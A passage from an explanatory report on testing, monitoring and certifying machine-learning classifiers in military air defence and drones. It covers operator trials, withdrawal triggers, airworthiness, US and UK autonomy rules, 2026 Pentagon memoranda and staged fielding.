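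Specialist teams can each approve a system and still miss a risk that falls between their specialties. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, a cyber security team looks for ordinary software weaknesses and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, but neither checks whether a patterned patch could make the robot move dangerously. A single assurance case for the whole system makes such a gap easier to find, because somebody has to write down which evidence covers each risk.

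### Operators, monitoring and withdrawal

The operator trials should compare the operator alone, the machine alone and the two together, which nobody has published for Patriot. Testers have to plant wrong labels to measure what share of them operators catch. If the true share is around 60 per cent, they need about 90 planted errors to measure it to within ten percentage points. Operators differ, so testers would learn little about the rest of the unit by showing all 90 to one sergeant. Planted errors are also far more common than real ones and make people suspicious, so operators will probably catch a smaller share in service.

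Once the classifier is in use, the crew can count false alarms every day. Missed drones are harder to count because somebody has to discover them by other means, such as a camera, a neighbouring unit's radar or wreckage. At five hostile tracks a day, collecting 100 tracks takes 20 days. With a true miss rate of 1 per cent, the classifier would miss four or more of those 100 about 2 per cent of the time. If the rate had risen to 5 per cent, it would miss four or more about 73 per cent of the time. Four misses in 100 tracks is therefore a reasonable trigger, although it works slowly and depends on the crew finding the misses.

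| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Four known misses in 100 hostile tracks | Withdraw the classifier and investigate |
| Snow, or another condition outside the envelope | Hide its labels until the condition ends |
| A retrained model | Keep the old version until the new one passes sealed tests |
| New radar software | Repeat the tests with the new radar output |
| A new type of attack drone | Stop treating a "bird" label as a reason to ignore a track, and test on the new type |

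The row about radar software matters because, as the National Academies committee warns, a sensor update can shift the data even if nobody has changed the model. Dirt building up on a sensor can do the same slowly, with no event for the crew to notice, so approval should also expire on a fixed date.

### When the learned model flies

Airworthiness rules concern whether an aircraft can fly without endangering people on the ground or other aircraft. A reconnaissance drone may therefore be airworthy even if it misses every tank. But if a learned model steers the drone, finds its position or avoids collisions, the model's errors affect flight safety, and the drone needs an assurance case for flight safety as well as one for its mission.

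In civil aviation, developers usually follow DO-178, a standard that requires them to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. Gariel and colleagues explain that this tracing does not work for a neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set in training. They propose specifying the conditions of use, testing the network on separate data and setting maximum error rates for particular situations, such as a nearby aircraft in good visibility. They also require the model to stay fixed in flight, because a network that kept learning would make untested decisions.

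The framework assumes that nobody can deliberately alter large parts of the camera's view of the sky, which is reasonable for a civil aircraft. But a military drone may encounter smoke, decoys, dazzling lights and false navigation signals, so its developers would have to add adversarial tests.

If an authority permits one catastrophic failure per million flight hours, showing by testing alone that a drone meets this limit, with 95% confidence, takes about three million hours without such a failure. That is equivalent to 100 drones flying day and night for more than three years. Engineers therefore also rely on design. If conventional software keeps the drone within limits of height, speed and area whatever the network recommends, the airworthiness case can rest mainly on that software, and developers can update the network without redoing the whole case. This separation doesn't work for collision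 avoidance that depends on a learned detector, because the conventional software can't steer around an aircraft that the detector missed.

Military drones mostly fall outside civil rules. The Military Aviation Authority regulates them in Britain, each service certifies its own aircraft in the United States, and NATO publishes airworthiness standards for larger and smaller drones. An army that retrains a drone's steering model every two weeks needs an airworthiness authority that can make decisions equally often. Otherwise, it has to leave the model unchanged between approvals.

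### What the rules require

Six sets of rules or principles are relevant to these cases. The British one is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, and the American one is the Department of Defense's DoDD 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*.

| Rules | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| UK JSP 936 | Ministry of Defence policy since November 2024 | Senior officers responsible for AI, risk assessment, evidence throughout the system's life |
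| US Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy, with an update ordered in June 2026 | Realistic testing, human judgement over force, senior review of some autonomous weapons |
| European Defence Agency's ten-step process | Voluntary example from May 2025 | Review and tests at every level from first idea to monitoring in use |
| NATO's principles of responsible use | Political commitment from 2021 | Defined uses, testing across the life cycle, a way to switch the system off |
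| EASA, SAE and EUROCAE | Civil aviation, with proposals and drafts in 2025 | Checks on data, training and the finished model |
| EU AI Act | Law | Nothing for systems used exclusively for military purposes |

None of these documents sets a maximum miss rate for a classifier. JSP 936 sends the riskiest proposals to senior officials or ministers, who have to judge whether the evidence is enough. NATO's principles leave certification procedures largely to its members.

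The European Defence Agency's process is more specific about the order of work. Developers start keeping numbered versions of code, models and data early, and later group the endless possible test situations into scenarios. The head of the research laboratory typically leads the first review, and the next panel consists of the research team and military experts. This criticism among colleagues is useful, but it does not replace an outside check before the system enters service.

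Civil aviation has the most detailed work on evidence for assurance. Gariel and colleagues report that a project by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, and the company Daedalean recommended tracing data to its origins and making training repeatable. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed guidance on trustworthy AI. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, were still drafting a joint standard for machine learning that year.

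The EU exclusion depends on a system's use. If a manufacturer also sells the depot's classifier to an airport, the airport's copy could come under the AI Act even though the army's does not.

Lawfare points out that Directive 3000.09 only specifies when a weapon system needs an extra formal review by senior officials, and does not ban any type of weapon. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated. The depot's classifier only advises the operator, so a gun that fires when the operator approves a target is still semi-autonomous and does not need that review.

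If the crew let the gun select its targets while they watch, it becomes an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Even then, the directive exempts it from senior review if it defends a staffed installation or vehicle against time-critical or saturation attacks and engages only objects, not people. The 2023 text extended the exemption to the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles. Both the exemption and Patriot's automatic mode for ballistic missiles rest on the assumption that the system recognises an attack correctly.

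An exempt weapon still has to pass realistic tests, and the directive requires further testing after changes, including changes that result from machine learning. The directive, as the National Academies committee quotes it, also requires the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation to judge whether the weapons that office oversees met rigorous standards in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action".

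The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal definition, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains. US diplomats defended this flexibility in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on the situation. An operator may select a group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, instead of a single target. If an operator sends interceptors against six Shaheds that then scatter, it is unclear how far the interceptors may search before they are choosing targets for themselves. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

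### Who checks

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. No new text appears to have been announced since the deadline of 3 September, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

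According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the memorandum also orders officials to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. If officials want suppliers to be frank about weaknesses, they will have to distinguish these contractual limits from technical information, such as a statement that nobody has tested a classifier in snow.

A revision of targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 also foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

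The office responsible for independently evaluating weapons has become smaller. Congress created the post of director of operational test and evaluation in 1983 so that somebody other than a weapon's developers would judge it. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. A smaller office can still evaluate a few programmes well, but learned models need fresh checks after every update, which adds work.

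Testing of autonomous systems is also moving closer to the people who want to use them. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists one office for technology development and developmental testing, and a task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. People who will fight with a system have good reason to want it to work and know the conditions better than outsiders do, but they may also be under pressure to deploy it on time.

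The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat exposes systems to conditions that no test range can reproduce. But combat records have a serious gap as evidence about an air defence classifier, because crews record the drones they shoot down more reliably than the ones nobody noticed. Combat also reveals a fault only after people have depended on the system.

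### Certification before purchase, or faster approval

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that Congress should require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, including proof of robustness, human oversight and other qualities. Its main argument is that by the time a system enters service, its makers have already chosen the training data, tests and operating envelope, and operators can do little about a weakness in any of them. It also argues that programmes gain supporters as they grow, which makes them harder to change.

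Each system would come with a model card, a document listing its training data and known gaps, the conditions in which it has been tested, its known failures and the uses for which it should not be fielded. This is close to a short assurance case. A commander could use it to find out, for example, that a particular software version had never been tested in snow.

The proposal's weak point is that learned models may last only weeks under contracts that last for years, so a certificate issued before the contract describes a version that the crew may never use. Small companies could also struggle to prove robustness before a sale, because the armed forces hold most of the relevant recordings. The group names no certifying body and sets no pass mark, so the proposal's effect would depend heavily on details that Congress would still have to settle.

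The group also proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. It argues that people need about three seconds to build basic awareness of a situation and gain little after seven. The research it cites includes a laboratory study of drivers, who face a different task. Five seconds would take most of the six that an interceptor's operator may have in a head-on approach. But the proposal excludes time-critical defensive systems, so much of air defence would probably be exempt from the minimum but still need certification.

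Hegseth made the opposite case in a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, accept relevant test results from other services, and issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. In a corrected copy of 5 November, Hegseth told them to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

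Troops without working defences have been killed, as at Port Shuaiba and Tower 22. The public accounts describe a refused request and other priorities, so these deaths don't show that safety approval caused the lack of defences. Faster certification would have helped only if a suitable system had been awaiting approval.

Two of Hegseth's instructions need care when applied to learned models. The first bars services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Retraining a classifier whose output affects firing should count as a material change, even if the hardware and program code stay the same. The second, to share test results, saves time, but a result from a dry American range supports a claim about a Baltic port only if the clutter and weather are similar as well as the drones.

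An official who is unsure about a request also has a reason to approve it, because anyone who refuses one has to sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force. That may be a sensible correction if officials used to refuse out of habit, but a fairer arrangement would also record approvals that turned out badly. The Pentagon's announcement, carried in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the memorandum does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members.

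The dispute depends partly on how quickly a hidden fault would be found, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two attack drones a month approach a site, and the crew miss 20 per cent of them without a classifier and 5 per cent with a good one. Delaying use for three months of testing leads to 6 × 0.15 = 0.9 extra missed drones. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that raises the miss rate to 50 per cent, which testing would find but the crew would notice only after a year. Skipping the tests then results in 0.1 × 24 × 0.30 = 0.72 extra missed drones on average, which is close to the figure for testing. If good monitoring would reveal the fault in two months, the figure for skipping the tests falls to 0.12.

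More frequent attacks raise both sides of that comparison equally, but the risk of mistaken shots depends on the amount of friendly air traffic. The case for testing first is strong at a quiet site beside a busy airport, where a delay does little harm and a fault could cause the system to shoot down an airliner. It is much weaker at a base under daily attack with no friendly aircraft nearby.

### Fielding in stages

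Staged fielding lets a crew benefit early from the uses in which errors do least harm, while evidence accumulates for the riskier ones. At the depot it could work like this:

| Stage | What the classifier may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run in the background, with its labels hidden from the operator | A week of false-alarm counts at the site |
| 2 | Point a camera at suspicious tracks | 300 test flights without a miss, and a red-team report |
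| 3 | Sound the alarm | Operator trials with planted errors, and 3,000 passes by friendly aircraft without an "attack drone" label |
| 4 | Show its label while the operator decides whether to fire | Approval renewed every six months and for each new version |

The 3,000 passes by friendly aircraft would support a claim that the classifier mislabels fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, if they are varied enough to count as independent. They are easier to collect than 3,000 attacks, because friendly aircraft fly past anyway and their positions are usually known.

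Hegseth's interim and time-limited approvals could serve as the legal basis for such stages. The certification camp could accept them too if an independent body held the sealed test set and every version came with a model card. A model card takes days to prepare, so requiring one would cause little delay. The remaining disagreement would be about stage 4, where a wrong label can contribute directly to a mistaken shot.

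The early stages can't supply every kind of evidence. While the classifier runs in the background, it encounters few real attacks, and nobody learns how operators will react to its advice. An opponent may also hold back a deception until crews rely on the system. The team therefore needs test flights and red-team work during the first two stages, when it could easily mistake an uneventful period for proof that the system works.

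Temporary approvals tend to become permanent, especially when a unit depends on a system and nobody has time to test it. An expiry date helps only if the classifier returns to the previous stage by default when the date passes. A commander under attack might still need stage 4 on the first day. The commander can then accept the risk openly, for a named version and a few days at a time, and record what evidence is missing so that the testers know what to collect first.
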